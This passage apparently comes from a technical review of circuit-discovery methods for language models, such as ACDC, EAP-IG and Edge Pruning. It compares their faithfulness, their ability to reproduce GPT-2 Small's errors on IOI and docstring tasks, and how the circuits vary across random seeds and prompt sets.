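EAP-IG beats EAP on 13 of the 14 tasks, so it is still the more reliable of the two under this measure. Its lead over ACDC on IOI is new and conflicts with Khadka's results. The circuits here are much larger than the 211 edges ACDC needed in that study, so the two results may apply to different circuit sizes. Edge subnetwork probing is last on IOI and far behind on acronyms, but Geng and colleagues trained it for at most 300 updates, so its scores are weak evidence about Edge Pruning, which normally trains for 3,000 steps.

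The InterpBench figures come from an easy version of the test. Geng and colleagues reproduced the benchmark's own circuits in an edge graph by keeping every outgoing edge of each circuit component, which expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587. Each method could therefore keep far more edges than the known algorithm uses. EAP's average is low because its Q is 59% and 26% on two models, while it averages 97.7% on the other eight.

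### Do the circuits make the model's mistakes?

GPT-2 Small gets almost every IOI prompt right, so a circuit that does the task well can match it closely on average without reproducing any of its errors. Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Geng and colleagues', therefore separated the prompts the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. GPT-2 Small got 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts wrong, and the small docstring model got 3,536 of 10,000 wrong. For each group, they measured how often a circuit chose the same answer as the model, from two names on IOI and 14 argument names on docstring.

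The table gives the share of the model's answers that each circuit reproduced when the removed edges carried resampled values. For the docstring task, it uses the larger ACDC circuit.

| Circuit | IOI, model right | IOI, model wrong | Docstring, model right | Docstring, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found | 91.2% | 40.6% | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| ACDC | 91.5% | 24.8% | 71.7% | 56.3% |
| EAP-IG | 97.8% | 51.4% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
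| Edge Pruning | 93.7% | 17.6% | – | – |

Edge Pruning has no docstring result because its official software doesn't support attention-only models.

On IOI, choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. Edge Pruning's circuit reproduces 17.6%, so it gives the correct name on most prompts where the model gives the wrong one. Its average logit difference is almost the same as the model's (a faithfulness of 1.002), so the average doesn't show this mismatch. Mean ablation widens the gap for every IOI circuit. With it, Edge Pruning reproduces 11.4% of the errors, ACDC 11.8%, the hand-found circuit 15.2% and EAP-IG 41.7%.

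One possible reason is that when the model errs, it only narrowly prefers the wrong name, so a small disturbance could reverse its answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a correct answer for which the model's preference was about equally weak. Edge Pruning still reproduced 84.3% of the correct answers but only 17.3% of the errors, so its circuits tend to favour the correct name even when the strength of the model's preference is matched.

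EAP-IG ranks first on IOI when the measure is errors, and Edge Pruning ranks last, although Edge Pruning has the best faithfulness score with the same ablation. But EAP-IG's circuit contains a fifth of the graph, and the extra edges may explain why it ranks first. The small difference between ACDC and Edge Pruning could also be due to circuit size. A fair ranking by errors would need circuits of equal size, so for now this finding mainly reduces confidence that a small, faithful circuit explains what the model does.

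The model's errors are rare in the prompts used to find IOI circuits, which could be why the methods' circuits often fail to reproduce them. Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC with half of the total weight on the errors. The resulting circuit reproduced 37.0% of them, up from 9.3%, but its agreement with the model on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On the harder ARC questions with Gemma-2, errors made up 38% of the discovery prompts, yet EAP-IG's circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

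The missing parts can be found, at least for the IOI circuit found by hand. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add at particular positions and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, these additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced a median of 29.3% of errors. Shifting the output towards the wrong name, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

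Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues replaced the object in these heads' input, for example changing "a bone" to "a snack", but left the rest of the circuit's input unchanged. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object should not affect who receives it, and an account of IOI based only on repeated names leaves out this influence.

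### Different circuits with the same behaviour

A method can also return different circuits for the same task when the random seed changes. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 seeds and got circuits that were about equally faithful, but most pairs had an intersection over union of 50% to 70%. By comparison, two random circuits of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 Small would share about 31 edges, an intersection over union of under 2%. The seed therefore has little effect on a ranking by faithfulness, but it could change a ranking by overlap with a reference circuit, especially when the methods are as close as Edge Pruning and ACDC were on the ROC curves.

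The choice of prompts has a similar effect on the other methods. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, each of the four methods returned 30 different circuits from 30 sets of prompts on both IOI and greater-than. EAP is deterministic, so its variation must come from the prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues examined whether such differences are meaningful. They divided words into bands by how common they are in the model's training data and ran ACDC three times on copying prompts from each band. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger, but this is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Edges specific to one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different edges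 that performed the same function.

As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. The same analysis then found differences in both structure and function, so it can detect separate mechanisms where they exist. For the copying task, they recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. They studied only ACDC, so their results don't change the ranking of the methods, but they do give less reason to rely on the exact list of edges from any single run.

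These results are also the best argument for measuring faithfulness. If many sets of edges can carry out the same computation, comparing edges with one reference penalises valid alternatives. Measuring faithfulness credits any circuit that works and, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* argued in 2024, exposes circuits that overlap heavily with the reference but don't work. The measures used in the later audits, Q and agreement on errors, are stricter or narrower forms of faithfulness. Both compare a circuit's answers with the model's while the rest of the model is ablated, so they also depend on the replacement values.

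This defence is limited because a circuit can give the model's answers without using the model's mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge for their own measure. Restoring clean values doesn't solve this, because those values may contain information the circuit could not have computed by itself. Isolating a circuit without disturbing its inputs remains an open problem.
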